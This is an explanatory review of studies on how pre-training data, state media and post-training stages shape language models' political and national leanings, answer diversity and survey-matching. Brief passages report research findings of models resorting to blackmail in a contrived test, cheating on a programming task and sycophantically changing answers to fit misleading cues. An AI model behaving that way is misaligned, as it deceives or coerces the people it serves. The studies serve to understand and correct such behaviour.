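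Correlation also doesn't measure how one-sided a model is. It compares patterns across issues, so doubling all of a model's stance scores would leave it unchanged. An extreme case can be calculated from the document counts that Ceron and colleagues give for Olmo 2, whose results closely resemble Olmo 3's. In Olmo 2's main pre-training corpus, 79 percent of the documents that take a side on liberal society support it, and 59 percent of those that take a side on restricting migration oppose the restrictions. A hypothetical model that took the left-leaning side of all eight issues in every answer would correlate with this corpus at 0.93. A correlation of 0.9 therefore doesn't distinguish a model as mixed as its data from one that never gives a right-leaning answer. It mainly confirms that the model and the data lean the same way on most issues. Research on image generators also examines whether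 the output is more one-sided than the data.

Comparing the scores directly would not fully solve this, because the data's score counts documents, while the model's score also depends on how consistently the model answers. Base models often fail to follow the instructions, which pulls their scores towards zero. If a model's stances look stronger after SFT, it may have acquired firmer positions or just become better at answering the question.

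The positions are also hard to trace to particular data. Correlations between the four pre-training corpora range from 0.93 to 0.997, so Falcon 2 would probably match Dolma 3 about as well as it matches its own corpus. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), models trained on seven different corpora all scored between 56 and 59 percent on CrowS-Pairs, which tests how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar alternative. The confidence intervals overlapped, so it would also be hard to tell from these scores which corpus a model was trained on.

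The stages of training are just as hard to separate. For Olmo 2, the same document counts give a correlation of 0.93 across issues between the main pre-training corpus and the SFT data, even though the SFT data are far more one-sided (97 percent of the documents that take a side on liberal society support it). A model could therefore learn all its positions from SFT, and they would still correlate strongly with its pre-training data.

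The better evidence for an early origin is that Olmo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and output exists by the end of pre-training. That seems right for the direction of the model's positions, although midtraining had already included some instruction data. This evidence doesn't show how much post-training strengthened those positions. The conclusion also may not apply to other subjects, since comparisons of models before and after post-training have found that national favoritism arises in post-training.

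### State media

An average over a whole corpus can hide how common a source is in text on one subject in one language. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for documents that shared long passages with those articles. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword.

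Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official sites would miss most of this text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted only pages on state media's own websites, which may be why it found that state media made up just 0.2 percent of the Chinese part of another open corpus. For Uyghur, which has much less text online, the share was 17.8 percent.

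Li and colleagues found that state media made up only 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025. But outlets under government control supplied 93 percent of those state media pages, up from 39 percent in 2013, partly because many independent broadcasters began blocking crawlers. Some developers filter such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language data by topic to limit state propaganda, and cites a network of sites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data.

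Waight and colleagues also tested whether training on state media can change a model's answers. They continued pre-training Llama 2 13B, whose training data included little Chinese, on either scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. Each version then went through standard post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons. The other two kinds of documents also made answers more favorable, but less so.

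This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers chose the data and the effect persisted after a round of post-training. The matched news articles also make it unlikely that the topics alone caused it. Still, a few thousand articles at the end of training may have more influence than the same articles scattered through trillions of tokens.

The evidence for commercial models is indirect because their training data are secret. Waight and colleagues gave several models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3 and 10 percent of the phrases, which suggests they had trained on the text. The team also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human judges, who saw both answers in the same language, found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to the Chinese government 75 percent of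 the time. For questions not about China, the figure was about 50 percent.

A comparison of 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language, found that where the press was less free, models tended to favor the government more in the local language than in English. Solomon Messing, one of the team, later repeated this test with newer models in 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favorable answers. Ordinary writers in these languages may also be more favorable to their governments than people writing in English, and censorship removes criticism from the web without adding state media. The language gap fits the state media explanation, but this test can't separate the effect of scripted articles from the effect of everything else people write, or can't write, in that language.

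## Comparing the same language model before and after post-training

Researchers can test how much post-training added to a model's positions by asking its base and post-trained versions the same questions. This is more direct than correlating the model with its training data, which cannot show how much post-training added. Both versions come from the same first training run, so they share its data, filtering and network size. If the researcher questions both in a comparable way and their answers differ, something in post-training caused the difference.

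Comparing a model before and after post-training shows only the combined effect of all the stages in between. A developer may have run supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning, each on different data. If two stages have opposite effects, they could cancel out. To measure each stage separately, researchers need copies of the model saved between stages, which few developers publish.

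The post-training of earlier models may also influence the base version. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out that Alibaba used earlier post-trained Qwen models to filter and balance the pre-training data for Qwen 2.5, and to write some of it.

### Questioning a base model

A base model continues text, so asking for its opinion may produce more questions instead of an answer. One solution is to write a multiple-choice question that ends with "Answer:" and read the probability the model gives each letter. This is quick, but the result can depend on trivial details of the prompt.

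Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, measured how much the details of a prompt affect a model's answers. They gave more than thirty models questions from the European Values Study, each with five possible answers. They used all 120 orders of the answers, labeled them with letters or numbers, ended the prompt with nothing, a space or a new line, and asked in eight languages, which made 5,760 versions of each question. A model that answered at random would give its most common answer about 20 percent of the time. Only seven models, all post-trained, gave theirs more than 40 percent of the time, and the most consistent reached 59 percent. A base model's answer to a single version of a question is therefore very weak evidence of how it would answer the other versions.

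Researchers can also have the base model continue a text in which someone is about to give an opinion. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave the model the start of an interview transcript in which an interviewer asks a survey question, and let it write the participant's reply. A second language model could match about 80 to 90 percent of the replies to one of the survey's answers, and it agreed with a human annotator 74 percent of the time.

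A third method asks the model nothing. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well models predict text that politicians have already written. Their main measure is perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ p over all tokens)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The calculation is the same for base and post-trained models, and neither has to follow an instruction.

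A base model can look neutral on multiple-choice questions when it is ignoring what the options say. Researchers usually ask each question with the two options in both orders and average the results, so a model that always picks option A will score exactly 50–50. A model that responds to what the options say but favors neither would get the same score, so the score alone can't distinguish between them.

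### Favoritism between countries

This problem matters for *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), a study of national bias that tested seven matched pairs of models from seven developers: one French, two American and four Chinese. Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft for entering its airspace. Other scenarios involve trade, espionage or border skirmishes. They filled in the names from a set of eight countries, which makes 28 pairs, and presented the scenarios in English, French and Chinese.

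Each type of scenario had two versions, one with the first country named as the aggressor and one with it as the defender. The models had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. A model with a real preference should name a different country for each question, so Bladon and Bent based their main results on the 31 scenarios where this usually happened.

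Scores are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of one country's probability divided by the other's. Zero means no preference, and a score s corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The post-trained version of Qwen 2.5 scored +2.91 for China in English, which is about a 95 percent probability of choosing China. The base version scored −0.15, or 46 percent, which is not reliably different from no preference.

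| Chinese model | Base score for China | Post-trained score for China |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 (46%) | +2.91 (95%) |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu AI) | −1.47 (19%) | −0.10 (48%) |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 (44%) | +0.17 (54%) |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 (38%) | −0.72 (33%) |

Post-training lowered China's score in all three Western models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4) by 0.72 to 2.04. Bladon and Bent conclude that six of the seven developers' models shifted in the direction associated with the developer's country or region, with Yi as the exception. If each model were equally likely to shift either way, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence (p = 0.032).

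The count of six depends on treating any fall in China's score as a shift towards the West, so it doesn't show that the American models favor the United States. Mistral, the French model, favored France only when the prompt was in French. Its score for France was −1.46 in English (19 percent) and +0.45 in French (61 percent). Five of the other six post-trained models also favored France in French, and Gemma did so more strongly than Mistral, at +0.57. Mistral stands out mainly for how much its score changed between English and French. Those two scores are hard to compare, though, because the combined probability it gave the two answer letters was only 9 percent in English, compared with 60 percent in French.

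The evidence is firmer that post-training made the models treat countries less equally. The spread of scores across the eight countries grew in six of the seven families. In those six, it ranged from 2.4 to 8.9 percentage points in the base models and from 7.7 to 33.6 points after post-training. In GLM it shrank from 19.9 to 3.8 points, but Bladon and Bent suspect that GLM's "base" model had already been trained on instruction data.

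Rewording the question did not remove Qwen's preference for China, and telling it to answer as neutrally as possible only reduced the probability that it judged China's action more justified from 96 to 80 percent. The preference was much stronger against the United States (+4.34) and Japan (+4.39) than against Indonesia (+0.78). Among invented countries, Qwen favored the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong and disfavored the English-sounding Bretherland, so it can't have been relying only on facts about real countries.

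But Qwen's preference for China mostly disappeared when it reasoned for a sentence or two before choosing. Its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its final choices were almost evenly split. GLM's score moved away from neutral, from −0.10 to −2.47, or about 8 percent for China. The 95 percent figure therefore applies to an immediate forced choice and is weak evidence of the answer a user would read.

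The study also covers only fairly small models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and leaves out subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen, where Chinese developers probably have the strongest preferences. It can't show whether developers intended the changes, because a developer who trained a model only to be helpful could have changed its treatment of countries by accident.

### Where the lean begins

Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias comes from post-training. But Ceron and colleagues found that, on policy issues, most base models already lean the same way as their post-trained versions. Lerner and Yvon also trace political differences to pre-training.

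Lerner and Yvon tested five pairs of base and post-trained models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families on party programs and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. For ten of these languages, they ranked five kinds of party by how well a model predicted their programs, with 4 points for first place and none for last. If a model predicted all five equally well, each would average 2 points. With the base models, social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3 points and nationalists 0.4 to 0.7, and post-training hardly changed these scores. Conservatives came second, so the ranking does not run from left to right. On speeches from the European Parliament, the perplexities of the base and post-trained versions correlated at 0.97 or higher across eight party groups.

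This is good evidence that post-training leaves a model's familiarity with political language mostly intact, but familiarity doesn't imply agreement. A model can predict a speech well because the speech is full of stock phrases, and it can predict arguments that it would never make in its own replies. Post-training mainly changes those replies, which this method doesn't measure. The result is more relevant to translation, since the post-trained models tended to translate a party's speeches worse when the base version predicted them less well.

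Base models can look neutral or mildly left-leaning, depending on the method used to test them. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) compared the vocabulary of base and chat models with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, classified the models' policy recommendations as left, center or right, and measured their tone towards 290 public figures. On all three measures, both kinds of model leaned left, but the base models generally did so less strongly. Rozado also gave the models three forced-choice political orientation tests, having earlier given 11 such tests to 24 chat models in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024). On the three tests, the base models scored close to the center.

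Separating the direction of a model's lean from its size resolves much of the disagreement about its origin. The correlations that Ceron and colleagues report do not measure how strong a model's stances are. Bladon and Bent's own scores also fit this account. In English, all seven base models scored below zero on China, and only Qwen and Baichuan changed sides after post-training, though Baichuan's final score is not reliably different from zero. In Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Yi, post-training strengthened the lean that the base model already had. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) recounts a similar 2023 result from Santurkar and colleagues, who found that instruction-tuned models leaned left more strongly than base models. They suggested that this was because the people who write the training examples tend to be young, educated and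 liberal.

Qwen fits this pattern less easily, because its base model had no measurable preference for post-training to strengthen. The two studies' different subjects may help explain this. The web has many arguments about taxes and childcare from which a base model can learn a typical position, but no ready answer to who was right in an invented airspace dispute. That could leave post-training more room to determine the model's answer. However, the two studies have no models in common, so we can't tell whether the subject or the choice of models made the difference.

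Pre-training also seems to have had some effect on this subject. When Bladon and Bent switched from English to Chinese, all seven base models moved in China's favor, by 0.06 to 0.81. On average, the shift was not reliably larger in the post-trained models (p = 0.66), and Qwen's score fell to +1.92. The shift in the base models would fit the evidence that state media influence what models learn from Chinese text. However, the Chinese prompts, which Claude translated, imitated the style of the state news agency Xinhua, and that style alone could have produced the shift.

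Measurement noise could also make post-training seem to change a model's preferences more than it does. Suppose a base model picks a side at random on 80 percent of questions and favors one side 75 percent of the time on the rest. Overall, it will appear to favor that side only 55 percent of the time. If post-training only teaches the model to stop answering at random, the figure rises to 75 percent, though the underlying preference hasn't changed. Rozado suggests that incoherent answers may have similarly weakened the base models' scores in his study.

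Bladon and Bent partly checked for this. Every base model except Mistral put at least 99 percent of its probability on the two answer letters, so those models at least recognized the format. That doesn't prove they weighed the scenario. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, four of five base models changed their answers in response to cues in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, only 0.2 to 4 percent as often as their post-trained versions did. Base models may make less use of what a question contains. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they cannot generally tell whether post-training creates a bias or makes an existing one visible, although they lean towards thinking it created the bias in Qwen. It would help to have the Qwen base model continue news reports about the same disputes and check which side its continuations take.

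For domestic politics, the direction of a model's lean probably comes from pre-training, and post-training often strengthens the lean. Qwen is the best evidence that post-training can also add a new preference, but it is a single model, and the result depends heavily on how the question is asked.

### Loss of variety

Post-training can also make a model's answers less varied. Kirk and colleagues reported this effect for RLHF in 2023, and more recent work gives a better idea of how large it is.

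West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions of it. They asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base model's answers were fairly evenly spread, while the post-trained versions strongly preferred 7, and Meta's own post-trained version chose it most of the time. By a standard statistical measure, the post-trained versions were roughly ten or more times further from an even distribution than the base model. The base model's most common answer was also 7, so post-training exaggerated an existing preference, as the mathematics of typicality bias predicts.

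This predictability was a disadvantage in rock-paper-scissors. West and Potts had the models play against a program that knew the probability of each of their moves. The larger base model lost 49 percent of rounds, and Meta's post-trained version lost 67 percent. In a small contest with human judges, the base models wrote the most original poems, while the post-trained models tended to write more pleasant ones.

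In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model with its post-trained versions on 15 tasks, including questions on contested values. They generated 16 replies to each prompt with each model and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The standard chat version kept 34 percent of the base model's variety, and the reasoning version kept 38 percent. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, the reasoning version kept 22 percent. The vocabulary stayed as varied or became more so, which means the models were often expressing the same content in different words.

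A measure of similarity in meaning can rate two replies as alike even when one supports a tax and the other opposes it. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also used a classifier that detects whether two texts contradict each other. By that measure, the reasoning version's replies on PRISM still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while the chat version's no longer did. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of positions or just incoherence.

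Some of the loss in variety is an improvement, because a model that stops making mistakes also gives fewer different answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 percent of the narrowing remained on one set of programming problems and 83 percent on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, an automated judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons, even though the post-trained models' stories were much more like one another. Nobody can make the same calculation for contested opinions, which have no set of correct answers.

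Different models can also give similar replies. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 replies to each. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, replies from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

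The study did not compare matched pairs of models, so it can't show that post-training caused the similarity. Models that learned from much the same web text might resemble each other anyway. Jiang and colleagues also used a naturally low baseline, the similarity between replies to unrelated requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20 to 32 percent of those pairs also exceeded 0.8 in similarity. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction.

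Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that one metaphor dominates. Of 750 replies from 15 other models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river, though the rest included many other comparisons, such as a pickpocket and a glacier. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so the models can still produce at least some of the less common answers. Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic about recovering variety after training, but they tried only switching off the model's written reasoning.

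Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Schaeffer and colleagues collected replies from people, who might well think of a river too. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) compared models with people on two tasks from psychology. Preference-trained models were generally less varied than those with only instruction fine-tuning, and no model was as varied as the human participants.

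### Matching the spread of survey answers

Surveys measure the range of people's political opinions, which can then be compared with a model's answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines distributional pluralism as giving each answer as often as a specified group of people does. The term comes from Sorensen and colleagues (2024), who distinguished it from Overton pluralism, in which a model presents a range of reasonable views, and steerable pluralism, in which a model faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request.

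Early work suggested that post-training makes a model's distribution of answers match people's less closely. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) cites Santurkar and colleagues (2023) and Durmus and colleagues' work on global opinion, which first appeared in 2023, as evidence that RLHF concentrates a model's probability on a few survey answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that later studies disagreed partly because they mixed two tasks, which they call emulation and estimation. In emulation, the model answers many times as a single respondent, and the researcher counts the answers. In estimation, the model directly predicts the percentage of people who chose each answer.

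They tested three matched pairs on both tasks, using 59 questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey of Americans. For emulation, they collected 100 replies to each question, both for the general public and for six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. The table gives the average error, the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the survey's.

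| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models imitated the public clearly better than the post-trained models did, but the results do not show that they imitated it well. An even split, which gives each of the four possible answers 25 percent and uses no information about opinion, would produce an error of 0.271. Two of the base models barely beat that, and the larger Olmo 3 did slightly worse. All three beat the even split on a second measure that penalizes near misses less, with errors of 0.415 to 0.457 compared with 0.582.

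Post-training also exaggerated the differences between groups. The gaps between the six groups were about 70 percent of their real size when the base models answered as group members, and about twice their real size when the post-trained models did, which suggests that the post-trained models' answers were stereotyped. Some of the difference could come from the prompts, because the base models continued an interview while the post-trained models followed an instruction to simulate a participant, although Grief-Albert and colleagues had set the post-trained models to sample more randomly than usual to encourage variety.

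When the models estimated how opinion was divided, post-training reduced the error in two of the three pairs and made little difference in the third. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger post-trained model, had an error of only 0.142. A post-trained model can estimate fairly accurately how opinion is divided and still give nearly the same answer every time it responds as a member of the public.

Such estimates can be useful. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked post-trained models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a given online comment toxic. For women, a single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. This shows that a model with a narrow range of answers can still be informative about a range of opinion, though it doesn't show that post-training produced the ability.

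If a chatbot answers every question about a higher income tax with the same balanced summary, it has lost all variety between replies and would fail a test of distributional pluralism. Yet each user may see more views than in a single reply from a base model, which might argue for only one side. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a suggestion by Sorensen and colleagues that current training may be compatible with Overton pluralism because longer replies typically include a few perspectives. However, according to Grief-Albert and colleagues, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found in 2026 that post-trained models still underrepresent the spread of people's views on open, subjective questions.

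## Training experiments: which stage and which data change a model's positions

To find out which stage of post-training or which data changed a model's positions, researchers have to train models themselves and vary one thing at a time.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, did this with four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They took 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At regular points during training, the model answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the average over a topic's questions counted as the model's position. The team used two measures of change:

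drift size = probability of a stance after training − its probability before training

drift time = share of the training steps the model needed to come close to its highest or lowest probability for that stance

The labels seem fairly reliable. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' on 92 percent of a sample of 100 answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's on 93 percent of 25,000 answers. However, answers stopped at 256 tokens, so the labeler could have missed a conclusion at the end of a long answer.

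### Fine-tuning on two datasets

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model. Both datasets are meant to teach a model to follow instructions, not to teach it opinions.

They changed the models' positions anyway, in different directions. In the smaller Llama model, SFT on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. SFT on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by just 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

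The datasets differ in the same way. Among the examples related to the 11 topics, 72 percent of WildChat's were neutral, while 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive. This is expected from the mathematics of SFT, which pulls a model towards the distribution of its examples. However, when the team looked more closely at 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62 percent resembled refusals and only 38 percent gave a balanced discussion, so a model trained on them may mostly have learned to decline. Alpaca's support covers topics favored by the left and by the right, so it looks more like a habit of agreeing with whatever the question is about than a political leaning.

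### Ordinary preference data

The team next ran preference optimization on the fine-tuned models, using two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared PPO and DPO with SimPO (simple preference optimization), which needs no reference model. SimPO fits the ratings with

chance of choosing a over b = σ(β × L(a) − β × L(b) − γ)

where L is the average log probability per token that the model gives an answer, and γ is a margin by which the preferred answer has to win.

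Preference optimization produced some shifts that are hard to call minimal, although Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage causes minimal drift or none. Training on UltraFeedback raised supportive answers on climate action by 0.20 with PPO and by 0.27 with SimPO, though by only 0.01 with DPO. On immigration, SimPO raised them by 0.18, more than the 0.15 from SFT on Alpaca. Neutral answers also became rarer with all three algorithms on all three topics in this comparison. The shifts are smaller than the one from WildChat.

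The explanation for the small shifts is still plausible. In most pairs from both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. Such pairs can teach a model little about which stance to take, but they can reward a direct answer over an evasive one. This may be why a model that had learned to decline became less neutral.

### Preference data that disagree

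To test this explanation, the team had Qwen2.5 72B write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained some models with the supporting answers marked as preferred and others with the opposing ones. The table shows how much this training changed the probability of the preferred stance when it started from the WildChat version of the smaller Llama model.

| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
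|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

The effect of DPO depended on the training data. DPO raised support for immigration by 0.02 with UltraFeedback and by 0.53 with pairs of answers that disagreed.

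Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO moves a model only partway when the preferred stance was rare after SFT. The abortion result doesn't fit that description, because a rise of 0.90 means that the probability of opposition went from at most 0.10 to at least 0.90. The description fits the smaller Qwen model better, where support for immigration rose by 0.56 but opposition by only 0.16.

They attribute PPO's weak effect to its KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the reference. In theory, however, PPO and DPO share the same optimum, and the penalty's strength, β, was 0.05 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, so PPO should have moved the model further. A likelier cause is the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights and was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. PPO also learns only from answers the model writes itself, so if the model rarely takes a side, there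 are few such answers to reward.

PPO had a larger effect when the smaller Llama model started from its Alpaca version. Training toward opposition with PPO raised opposing answers by 0.37 on immigration and 0.54 on economic and social policy, compared with 0.26 and 0.31 for DPO. This result makes it hard to rank the algorithms by how far they move a model's positions. The paper also reports exactly the same shifts for the Alpaca version of Qwen, on every topic and with every algorithm. One set is almost certainly a copying error, and it could be either, so the evidence comes from only one model.

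The paper's account of β in DPO is also doubtful. Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller β keeps the model closer to the reference and a larger one lets it drift. *Value Drifts* uses the ordinary definition of β, which is usually read the opposite way, and the paper's own description of β in PPO follows the usual reading. A larger β does allow more change in the notation of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, where Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) multiply the KL penalty by 1/β.

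Bhatia and colleagues report that an experiment with different values of β confirmed their account. A run that stops early could produce this result, since β also scales the size of DPO's updates, but the result wouldn't follow from DPO's objective. A developer who lowered β to protect a model's positions could well make those positions shift more.

### What SFT passes on in Gemini

SFT also seems to matter most in some much larger models. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only Gemini's usual SFT to the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The team compared the resulting models with the released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests covered difficult ethical choices, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, cheating on a programming task, and replies to 50,000 anonymized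 user prompts.

The two kinds of model scored similarly. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pre-training and SFT together, and warned against assuming this is true of other model families. None of these tests measured political positions, so the result supports *Value Drifts* only by analogy.

Even when SFT causes an unwanted trait, deleting the examples that show it often fails to remove it. Google DeepMind investigated why in a follow-up study of three traits that Gemini 3 Flash had after SFT: expressing distress when repeatedly told it is wrong, doubting that the year is really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test.

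The researchers fine-tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and changed only which model had written the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the blackmail and the doubts about the date persisted. With Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models, both mostly disappeared. Distress, by contrast, hardly depended on which model wrote the answers, but it fell when the prompts changed.

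The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Training on Gemini's answers to those prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest was enough to produce the doubts about the date. Training on Olmo's answers to those prompts and Gemini's to the rest removed the doubts. But when the researchers deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the others, the doubts remained almost as strong. The same happened with blackmail and 540 prompts that involved role-play.

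Gemini's other answers must therefore be enough to teach the model the trait. They may contain milder versions that a filter misses, or the model may infer from them what kind of assistant it is meant to be. The researchers could not tell which. They did not test political positions, but if those work the same way, deleting the political examples from SFT data might leave a model's lean intact, and replacing the answers would work better.

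The follow-up also makes it harder to credit SFT with a model's traits. When another model writes the SFT answers, it can pass on traits it acquired through its own reinforcement learning. In an experiment that varies only the latest model's training, those traits would appear to come from SFT.

### Giving in to cues

A model's position can also depend on hints in the prompt. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* traced when this susceptibility appears, using released copies of Olmo 2 7B. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. Among questions the model got right without the cue, the cue flipped 5.3 percent of answers in the base model and 57.7 percent after SFT. No later stage changed the behavior as much.

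This figure measures more than sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Only one of the seven kinds of cue was a user's opinion, such as a remark that C must be the answer. Others included an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier reply attributed to the model. The final version of Olmo 2 accepted the fake reply about 99 percent of the time. SFT may have taught the model to rely more on everything in the prompt, helpful or not.

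The result also comes from a single model that had to answer with one letter and no reasoning. The pattern didn't hold for Qwen 2.5, whose base version followed cues more often than its post-trained version. Every question had a correct answer, so the study doesn't show how much a user's politics would change a model's answers on matters of opinion.

### Moving a model left or right

Weeber and colleagues used DPO to push post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 to the political left or right. They took 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from English-language party manifestos and asked the model whether it agreed with each one. To train a left-leaning model, they marked agreement with the left-leaning statements and disagreement with the right-leaning ones as preferred. For a right-leaning model, they did the opposite.

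All the training data were in English, but the models' positions also moved in German, French, Spanish and Italian. The only significant difference between languages was in the right-trained Llama's support for the welfare state. The shift to the right was larger than the shift to the left, probably because both models already leaned left.

This is good evidence that a lean learned in one language can spread to others. It is compatible with the differences Waight and colleagues found between Chinese and English, since Weeber and colleagues tested only Western European languages, whose speakers live under fairly similar political systems. A gap that comes from the pre-training text could also remain after further training shifts every language by the same amount.

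The effect was weaker outside the training format, in which the models chose from set answers. When they wrote opinionated summaries on topics such as privatization, even the right-trained versions still mostly leaned left, though less than before.

### Training for consistency

A developer might instead want a model to treat both sides alike. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for differences that appear only when replies are compared. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity on request. When asked for the same about Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and offered narrower criticisms.

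Their test has 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. The model argues for and against each subject, and another language model scores the replies in two ways:

- *Sentiment Consistency* compares the two replies in a pair and gives a high score if they use similar framing, tone and caveats.
- *Helpfulness Consistency* scores each reply separately for how fully it does what the user asked, then averages the scores.

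Despite its name, the helpfulness measure scores how helpful a model is to both sides, not how consistent it is, so a model that was equally unhelpful to both would get a low score. The two measures are useful together because each penalizes a way of scoring well on the other. A model can keep its tone consistent by hedging everything, and it can be helpful to everyone by writing propaganda for whichever side the user names.

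Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B with reinforcement learning on about 500 prompts for each goal. For the sentiment goal, a judge compared each reply with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic. The reward was highest for a reply halfway between them, and the training software multiplied it by a second score for helpfulness:

reward = score for balance × score for helpfulness

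An empty or broken reply therefore earned nothing, however balanced it was, and a reply that sat on the fence earned little.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency (%) | Helpfulness Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 20.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3 14B after training | 61.5 | 95.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 |

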